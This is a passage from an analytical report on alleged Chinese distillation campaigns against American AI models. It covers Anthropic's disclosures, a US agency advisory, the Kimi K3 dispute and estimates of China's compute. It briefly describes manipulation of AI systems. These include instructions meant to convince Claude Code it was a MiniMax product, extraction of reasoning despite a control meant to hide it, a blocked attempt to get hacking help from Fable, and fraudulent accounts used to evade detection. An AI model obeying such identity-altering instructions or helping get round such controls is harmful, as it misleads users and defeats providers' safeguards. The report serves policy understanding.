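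Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also informed White House officials, and it said the operators mainly targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to plan and carry out long tasks (The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*). If the dates are right, the campaign started the day before the White House memo and continued for six weeks after it.

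### How providers recognize distillation

A single request often looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Many ordinary customers might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Providers therefore look for what accounts have in common. Anthropic found that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs that US agencies recommend watching for, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limits almost immediately. None of these signs proves distillation, because a company that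 tests its own product on thousands of similar questions may produce some of the same patterns.

Connecting a group of accounts to a particular company takes more evidence. Anthropic says it used network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. Anthropic has "high confidence" in all three attributions, but outsiders cannot check them because it has not published the records. The June accusation is less specific about who was involved, since "operators affiliated with Alibaba" could include contractors as well as employees.

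The counts are also inexact because resellers mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It may have counted some ordinary requests as distillation and missed some distillation. Its logs cover only what happens on its own servers, so it cannot tell from them whether anyone trained a model on the answers.

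Agencies may get better warning from the logs, though, than from published papers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An agency that received this information promptly would learn which skills a Chinese developer was trying to improve, perhaps months before the results appeared in a product.

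### The advisory of September 2026

The government made its most detailed accusations on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's two disclosures had not mentioned StepFun or Z.ai. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They also wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but they did not accuse it of ordering them.

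For each company, they listed the American models it had used and, in most cases, the skills it wanted. For instance, they wrote that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. They also wrote that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an accusation that led to a separate dispute. Unlike Anthropic, they did not give the number of exchanges for each company.

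In their accounts of the individual companies, the agencies do not say how they know any of this. Some details look like they came from American companies' logs. For example, MiniMax supposedly sent instructions meant to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. Other passages describe how the Chinese companies manage and check the traffic on their own side, which an American provider would have trouble seeing. The lists also combine models from four American competitors. Either those competitors pooled their records, or the agencies had a source closer to the Chinese laboratories, or both.

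The agencies' boldest judgment is that distillation is "the critical core" of the six companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company may work hard to get data that improves its models only a little, especially if the data is cheap. Although the effort is good evidence that the companies wanted the data, it is poor evidence of how much the data helped.

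### Checking the advisory's dates

The entry on DeepSeek contains an error. The agencies write that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3, but release dates show that several of those models did not exist yet.

| Released | American models listed for DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own models |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | | V3, R1 |
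| February to March 2025 | Claude 3.7 | First V3 update |
| April to May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | R1 update |
| July to August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2, experimental version |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names that OpenAI used. The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

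Of the models on this list, DeepSeek could have used only the older OpenAI ones for the original V3 and R1. Every Claude, Gemini and Grok model on it came out after R1, so the advisory is not evidence that DeepSeek used Claude, Gemini or Grok to build R1.

The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek kept updating V3 until December 2025, and V3.2 came out late enough for its training to have included answers from every model on the list. The MiniMax entry also seems to use one name for later versions. It lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a source for MiniMax's M2, which came out in October, but MiniMax released an updated M2.1 in December. This explanation does not work for R1, which DeepSeek last updated in May 2025, before four of the listed models came out. The end date is wrong in either case, because nobody could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the end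 of September 2025.

The most likely explanation is that the agencies merged records from a longer period under the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models. They do not appear to have published a correction or clarification. Moonshot's list has smaller oddities. It counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which nobody needs a fraudulent account to use because OpenAI released its weights.

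The error suggests that nobody with a working knowledge of the models checked the lists before publication, which fits the shortage of technical staff that Tim Fist had described to Congress a year earlier. It casts little doubt on the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models, but it would matter more in an enforcement case, where the government has to show what a company did and when.

### What Congress and Reuters added

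The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published their joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They found that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities, but this may not be independent confirmation. The committees collected most of their own documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, a maker of programming software. Those companies use Chinese models and would know little about how Chinese developers trained them. On distillation, the committees could draw on classified briefings, talks with American AI developers and the September advisory. If the advisory also relied on the developers' logs, Congress received the same evidence both from the developers and through the advisory.

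The committees also raised a concern about American data-labeling companies, which pay people to write and grade training examples. These companies have been supplying Chinese developers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Chinese laboratories can therefore buy some American expertise legally and openly, and account monitoring will not detect it.

In a November 2026 article carried by The Straits Times, Reuters reported evidence that did not depend on American companies or officials. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Besides the Shanghai Jiao Tong University project that used OpenAI's o1, they found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The researchers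 refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for AI agents that work together on programming problems.

These authors published under their own names, so it is clear who did the work. But their projects were mostly small and reveal little about covert campaigns or how the leading laboratories trained their best models. The documents also show that Beijing encourages distillation in general. Eight Chinese government agencies included guidance on it in a January 2026 manufacturing policy, but Reuters found no official instruction to distill American models.

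China's embassy in Washington called the accusations in the April memo baseless, according to Particle.news' *White House Says China Is Running 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns*. Chinese officials were less dismissive in private when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitment, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. Chinese developers have since asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection, one person told Reuters. This suggests at least some of them think the accusations could apply to their own work.

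The companies have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's accusation in June, and Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not answer Reuters. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai interprets the April memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

The evidence that distillation happened is strong, because American companies, US agencies and Chinese researchers have all described it. The evidence about who ran the covert campaigns is good, but most of it is secret, and the public part comes mainly from one company.

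### What the companies share and why

Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to exchange information about distillation by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. They share some of it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Sharing helps because a laboratory that spreads its requests across several American providers may not stand out to any one of them.

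AI companies have shared only limited information with each other about distillation, partly because competitors who exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law. Just Security reports a proposal for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to declare narrow sharing of this kind acceptable, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. In the April memo, Kratsios promised that the government would tell companies what it learns about distillation tactics and the actors who use them. In June, President Trump ordered the protection of American models from Chinese distillation in a national security memorandum, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

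Agencies still rely mostly on companies to volunteer information about distillation. Current export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorized distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune, so BIS receives no license applications or shipping records that would reveal it. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, would create a confidential channel for companies to make reports but would not require them to use it, so a company could still withhold information about a campaign that embarrassed it.

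The companies also have reasons of their own to make these accusations. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the developers they accuse, whose models often cost much less, and customers may hesitate to buy a product that Washington describes as stolen. Anthropic also supports the chip controls. In its February disclosure, it argued that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls fail, when that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It sent the June letter shortly before a Senate hearing on AI.

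Still, the accusations can hurt the company that makes them. Osmonbekov wrote that the Alibaba dispute raised the question of whether a leading developer can defend its advantage, which is awkward for a company planning to sell shares. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the 28.8 million exchanges, because reporting them could make investors worry that a rival could easily copy its product. Its interest is more likely to affect how it describes the importance of the exchanges than whether it reports them honestly.

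American developers have distilled each other's models too. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, Engadget reports. Distillation is therefore not an advantage unique to Chinese developers, though this does not excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

### How much capability the answers provided

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much text the Chinese companies obtained. Anthropic has not published the average length of an exchange, so the table uses an assumed average of 2,000 tokens. It compares the result with the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3.

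| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 2,000 each | Compared with V3's pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 57.6 billion | 0.4% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.2% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Total | About 45 million | About 90 billion | 0.6% |

At 500 tokens per exchange, the total would be about 0.15 percent of V3's pre-training text, and at 10,000 tokens, about 3 percent. In either case, the answers could not have replaced pre-training. The total excludes whatever the companies took from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and any exchanges that Anthropic did not detect.

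The same numbers look very large compared with post-training data. DeepSeek taught V3 to follow instructions with about 1.5 million examples. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are almost nine times that number, and Alibaba's are 19 times. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are only a tenth of it, although DeepSeek may have taken far more from OpenAI. In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A laboratory can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a short reply may be more useful than its length suggests.

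The answers were also cheap. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's 2025 list price for output from its mid-range Sonnet models, 90 billion tokens would cost $1.35 million, and DeepSeek's share would cost $4,500. The agencies complain that DeepSeek's published training cost leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. Given these prices, the omitted cost is mainly what American companies spent to develop the models that produced the data.

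People who think distillation matters a great deal can point to its low cost and high value. The agencies wrote that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost. The campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, which developers improve mostly in post-training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use from one expensive query, since a team can keep a good answer and train on it many times.

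The House Select Committee on the CCP went further in an April 2026 report, finding that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign chip-making equipment, rented American chips, imported memory and stolen model capabilities. The finding covers all four together, so it would hold even if distillation contributed the least.

Skeptics reply that developers can use copied answers to refine a model but not to build one. Chan told Congress that distillation helps only "to a limited extent" and does not fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories, which have published innovations that American researchers recognize. A model that only imitates another also tends to stay behind it, at least until its developer adds other kinds of training. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other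 people's breakthroughs.

The timing of China's gains does not show whether distillation caused them. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), uses an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On its approximate figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. The agencies date Moonshot's distillation to mid-2025 onwards and MiniMax's to late 2025, so most of the narrowing came before the largest known campaigns. Earlier distillation that nobody counted may have contributed to the narrowing, and the later campaigns may have kept the gap from growing further. SCSP cautions that convergence does not establish causation.

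Just Security supports sanctions on the laboratories but acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any of them. The evidence may already be enough for BIS to add more of them to the Entity List, which requires only reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted against US interests. Estimating distillation's effect on Chinese capabilities would take an experiment. DeepSeek has released the base version of V3, which has not gone through post-training, and Anthropic may still have the answers it sent to the accounts it banned. CAISI could train one copy of the base model on those answers and another on the same number of examples written without American models, then compare their results on the same tests. No agency has published such a comparison.

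## The dispute over how Moonshot trained Kimi K3

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips and Anthropic's best public model to develop Kimi K3. US officials have rarely made such specific public claims about how a single Chinese model was trained, so this case is a useful test of what they know.

### The dates and the four claims

Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 16 July and promised to release its weights by 27 July (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*). On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 mostly beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but lost to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) wrote that analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

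Anthropic launched Fable 5 earlier in 2026. The US government temporarily imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable returned on 1 July, about two weeks before K3's launch.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, made his accusations in a post on X, which NDTV quoted at length. He made four separate claims:

- Moonshot distilled Fable "for the development of its K3 model".
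- To do this, it built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could switch quickly between several ways of reaching American models, to avoid detection.
- It acquired servers with GB300 chips, a high-end Nvidia product that US rules keep from China.
- It also used GB300 systems in Thailand, probably to train its models.

Kratsios said the government had "information" but presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The next day, CAISI and UK AISI released their joint test of K3's hacking ability (Axios, 2026, *White House draws new AI line on China*). Outsiders could read the test's scores and method, but the White House published nothing similar about K3's training.

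The first claim is also loosely worded. Moonshot could have used Fable "for the development of" K3 by training K3 on millions of Fable's answers, or by having Fable grade a few thousand of K3's answers.

### Whether there was enough time

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the first claim on X: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Xian was counting from Fable's release on 1 July. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute and co-founder of the startup Snorkel AI, also thought it almost impossible to train such a strong model on Fable so quickly. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV wrote, without offering proof, that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May.

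Xian doesn't count the period before the export controls, when Fable was also available. Even if Moonshot had only the 15 days, the objection is much stronger for pre-training than for post-training.

Pre-training K3 takes about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for every 10 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the total would be about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, 5,000 H100s would take about four months, and finishing in 15 days would require about 40,000 H100s. Moonshot must therefore have done most or all of the pre-training before 1 July, and Xian and Hancock are right that it could not have built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers.

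Adding those answers near the end would have been much faster. Anthropic later attributed to Moonshot more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 3.75 million exchanges in 15 days, two and a half times the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach V3 to follow instructions. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, training K3 once on all of them would take about 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the same 5,000 chips could do in about 40 minutes.

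In practice, a developer has to filter the answers, train on them several times and test the result, which could take days or weeks. But 15 days would be enough for a late round of post-training, so Kratsios could be right about Fable even though Moonshot built most of the model without it.

### How much distillation could explain

K3's size probably explains much of its performance, since it has 75 percent more parameters than V4-Pro. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of K3's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had joined OpenAI, called Kimi a genuinely capable model, NDTV reported.

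The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation for K3's performance but "nothing close to the whole story". One reason was that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on the capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. If K3 is about as good as the trend predicts, its performance can be explained without a special boost from Fable. However, developers of earlier Chinese models may also have trained on answers from American models, in which case the trend already includes some benefit from distillation.

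Skeptics also argue that a model picks up another's style from its answers more easily than its hardest skills. K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics, which The Decoder took as a possible sign of distillation, may fit that pattern. Anthropic, however, says its own research found that distilling a frontier model can help another model gain dangerous hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking. If that is right, K3's poor hacking scores are weak evidence against heavy distillation.

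### When K3 calls itself Claude

Soon after the launch, people shared a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis that found K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Critics online attributed a figure of 15 percent to him and objected that nobody had corroborated it.

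The rate at which a model calls itself Claude is better evidence than a screenshot of one strange answer, which anyone can get and post. But the rate has to be compared with that of other models trained on recent web pages. If those models call themselves Claude 1 percent of the time, a rate of 15 percent for Kimi K3 would be striking. The rate may also depend on how the question is worded, whether it is in English or Chinese, and whether the user's software mentions Claude.

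Even a high, well-measured rate would not show that Moonshot had used Fable. Opus also calls itself Claude, and AI Productivity reported that an earlier Kimi model answered "I'm Claude" when a user asked what it was. The site said Moonshot might have trained Kimi on Claude's answers or might have been passing users' questions to Claude.

In September, Anthropic reported conduct by Moonshot that matches the second explanation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a ten-day period in which Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Some people who asked Kimi what it was may therefore have received Claude's answer.

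Relaying could also explain Greenblatt's result if he tested K3 through Moonshot's service, the usual way to reach it before the weights came out in late July. Anyone with enough chips can now repeat the analysis on the downloaded model, which cannot forward questions to Anthropic. If its outputs still identify it as Claude, that would rule out relaying as the explanation.

### Fable or Opus

Anthropic's September disclosure is the best public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude while developing K3. The 23 million exchanges in three months were almost seven times the 3.4 million that Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot in February. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges and built a system to extract Claude's reasoning from them for training, despite a control meant to hide that reasoning. Anthropic's account also supports Kratsios's second claim, about an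 internal platform, although Anthropic does not describe the platform in the same terms.

It does not support his claim about Fable, however. Anthropic writes that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the relayed requests to Opus, and that only one case in the document, a distillation case, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The case that describes attempts to use Fable is about Z.ai, whose staff wanted help with hacking and gave up because Fable's safeguards got in the way. By Anthropic's account, then, Moonshot's known campaign did not use Fable.

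Shortly before, US agencies had repeated the Fable charge in their September advisory, which accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3, CyberScoop reported. The NSA and the FBI have their own sources, so their support is stronger evidence than a second post by Kratsios would have been. But they published no more evidence than he had, and the mistakes in the advisory's list for DeepSeek are a reason to be cautious about exact model names.

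The agencies and Anthropic could both be right. Moonshot may have bought saved conversations with Fable from a reseller, as Anthropic says another Chinese company, SenseTime, did with other Claude conversations. In that case, Anthropic would have seen only the reseller's customers. Moonshot may also have used accounts that Anthropic never connected to it, or the agencies may have a source inside the company. Officials may instead have known that Moonshot had distilled Claude and wrongly assumed that it had used the newest model.

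Anthropic's plan to sell shares gave it a reason not to disclose that a competitor had copied its best public model, but there is no evidence that it hid anything.

The objection that Moonshot had only 15 days doesn't apply to the charge that it trained K3 on answers from Opus, because Opus was available throughout May and June. By naming Fable instead, Kratsios made an accusation that was easier to attack and that the available evidence would later support less well.

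### The GB300 chips and Thailand

The two claims about chips have less public support than the claim about distillation. Two days after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot had not said what hardware it used to build K3. However, Moonshot is a partner of Huawei, which was showing its new Atlas 950 computing system at a conference in Shanghai that week.

*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of the model, offers a weak clue about which chips Moonshot used to train it. During training, Moonshot adapted K3 to store its parameters in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 and to calculate with 8-bit numbers in a related format. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, handles both formats directly. But Huawei designed its Ascend 950 chips to do so too, and a developer might choose the formats to suit its customers' chips.

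A GB300 chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The four-month training run estimated above would therefore need about 2,000 GB300s, or 28 of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them. Those racks would fit in one hall of a data center, so officials could easily miss them in a country with many new data centers.

American investigators already suspected the Bangkok company OBON of helping to smuggle servers with Nvidia chips to China, with Alibaba among the final customers, Bloomberg reported in May (The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). Another Thai company, SiamAI, denied exporting any AI servers to China (The Standard's *Thailands SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China*). These reports make it more believable that a Chinese developer could get restricted chips through Thailand, but neither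 concerns Moonshot.

Kratsios's two chip claims had different legal implications. Bringing GB300 servers into China without a license would break the export controls, but Kratsios did not give the location of the servers Moonshot acquired. Renting time on GB300s that stayed in Thailand was a legal gray area until BIS issued its remote-access rule in November, so Moonshot may not have broken an American rule even if the Thailand claim is true.

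Kratsios was also less certain about what the Thai chips were for than about Moonshot's access to them, and he did not say that Moonshot had trained K3 on them. A developer might use rented chips to train a different model or to answer customers' questions. The Insider reported that K3 was so popular that Moonshot ran short of computing power and had to stop accepting new users within days.

### Replies and sanctions

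ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reported that neither Moonshot nor Anthropic had commented officially by 23 July. Xian's post was therefore the closest thing to a reply from Moonshot. Moonshot later declined to comment on Anthropic's September findings, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. The Thai government does not appear to have publicly answered the claim about GB300s.

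China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026). The second claim is much stronger, since Chinese researchers have described distilling American models in their own papers.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist and might impose sanctions if it confirmed that the company had violated American intellectual property, Thairath reported. The intellectual property argument would not be simple. Shen cited several AI experts who wrote on X that nobody holds a copyright on a model's output. Fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips would give the government firmer grounds to act.

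In November BIS added seven companies, including Megaspeed's Thai affiliate and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List over the risk that they would divert advanced chips. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in Global Times, names the seven, and Moonshot is not among them. Officials also weigh diplomacy and trade when they decide whom to list, so Moonshot's absence does not show that the evidence against it was weak. But BIS needs only reasonable cause to act, so if the government had been confident in all four claims, it would have had grounds to list Moonshot too.

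### What officials knew and what they could publish

Kratsios made his accusations six days after K3's launch. Officials may have learned about the distillation and the chips only after the launch, too late to warn policymakers that Moonshot was preparing a strong model. If they knew earlier, they could have given that warning, but none has become public. Anthropic's logs from May and June could have provided some notice, though a large volume of requests does not show how good the resulting model will be.

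The relaying also gave Anthropic an unexpected view of Moonshot's customers. One customer, who Anthropic thinks likely had ties to the Chinese military, believed they were using Kimi when they asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. American companies can apparently get information about Chinese AI use that an intelligence agency would struggle to collect, but only while Chinese developers keep sending them the data.

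Anthropic could settle much of the argument about Fable by publishing daily counts of the requests each Claude model received from accounts it connects to Moonshot. If Moonshot got Fable's answers from a reseller, the government would need to release the reseller's records or describe them in enough detail for Anthropic to check. Moonshot could answer the charge with dated copies of K3 from before and after Fable's first release. If the earlier copy scored almost as well as the final one, Fable could not have contributed much, even if Moonshot used it.

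The most useful evidence about the chips would be server serial numbers, sales records, or a Thai data center's list of customers and the hours they used. Officials could publish the number of chips and the dates without naming a source, which would let outsiders calculate whether Moonshot could have trained K3 on those chips.

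## Estimating how much computing power Chinese developers have

US agencies do not appear to have published an estimate of how many AI chips Chinese developers can use. Outside researchers' estimates for 2026 range from the equivalent of under 3 million Nvidia H100 chips to about 6 million. The researchers add up the chips that Chinese companies bought legally, chips smuggled into China, chips that the companies rent abroad, and chips made in China.

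These chips differ greatly in speed, so ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and most other studies convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100. The conversion leaves out memory, so it understates the usefulness of chips such as Nvidia's H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has more memory than an H100 and runs finished models well.

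### What a tenfold error would change

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and gets 35 percent of their peak speed, roughly what DeepSeek got for V3:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 80 times the compute used to pre-train V3. With 10,000 chips, the developer would have 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 8 times V3's compute. That is enough to train a model of Kimi K3's size on about 43 trillion tokens. With 100,000 chips, it could train a model that uses three times as many parameters per token on three times as much text, or it could finish the smaller run in nine days and spend the rest of the quarter on experiments. An agency that undercounted the chips by a factor of ten would wrongly rule out the larger model.

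A national total alone does not show how much computing power each developer has for training, because many companies share the chips and use a large part of them to serve customers.

### Chips bought legally

Legally sold chips should be the easiest to count, since Nvidia knows what it sold. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US license requirement of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). They amount to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips was probably well over a million, because an H20 has only about a sixth of an H100's computing speed. These figures exclude older chips that Nvidia sold legally before the 2022 and 2023 rules.

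The H200 is harder to count. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new ones for Chinese customers by early March 2026, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing's import approvals. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still called successful shipments into China highly uncertain. Many H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong and could trickle into the mainland, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Because the H200 matches the H100's peak speed, 250,000 of them would add more computing power than all those H20s. Even an estimate limited to legal sales therefore depends on how many H200s have reached the mainland.

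### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips go unreported, so analysts have to infer the total from the cases that come to light. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 20,000 to 800,000.

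Epoch AI built on earlier work in April 2026 and made two estimates, one from each end of the trade. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China. By the end of 2025 these allegations covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine tenths of that total comes from two cases, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving chips imported by Megaspeed, the company in Senator Cantwell's complaint. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Some or all of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China.

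Epoch then had to guess what share of all smuggling gets noticed. It settled on about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 25 percent would imply a total of 600,000, a rate of 10 percent would imply 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent would imply fewer than 190,000. Examining the individual cases more carefully would not remove this uncertainty.

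The second estimate is based on sales by dealers in China, who can legally sell smuggled chips and advertise to find customers. Reporters had found dozens of these dealers. Epoch, following Grunewald and Fist, multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the second gives 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than that of either method, partly because Epoch averaged the two. Some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates, so the methods are not fully independent.

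Estimates of computing power depend on the kind of chip almost as much as the number. Epoch estimated about 280,000 smuggled chips for 2025, 30 percent more than an earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 216,000. But Epoch thought a larger share of them were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so its estimate of their computing power was 54 percent higher.

### Chips rented abroad

Estimates of rented computing power have the weakest basis, because cloud companies do not publish what share of their chips Chinese customers use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 post, narrows the amount rented only to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Its author was not aware of cloud companies reporting the share to the US government either.

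Newer estimates are much narrower. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimated in October that rented capacity was about 1 million H100-equivalents and would rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated it at roughly 1.2 million, but said its numbers were illustrative.

Analysts estimate Chinese developers' computing power by finding data centers and then working out who the tenants are. ChinaTalk used Epoch's records of sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, which together added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch links to Chinese tenants. Two belong to DayOne, which gets 69 percent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video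 platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and no other company seems a better fit. But the revenue figure doesn't show what share of DayOne's chips this customer uses, and a company like ByteDance may use many of them to recommend videos.

BIS had one source that outsiders lacked until a House disclosure on 19 November. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The applications show how much computing power the two companies wanted, which was about equal to all the computing power China rents, but not how much the companies already use.

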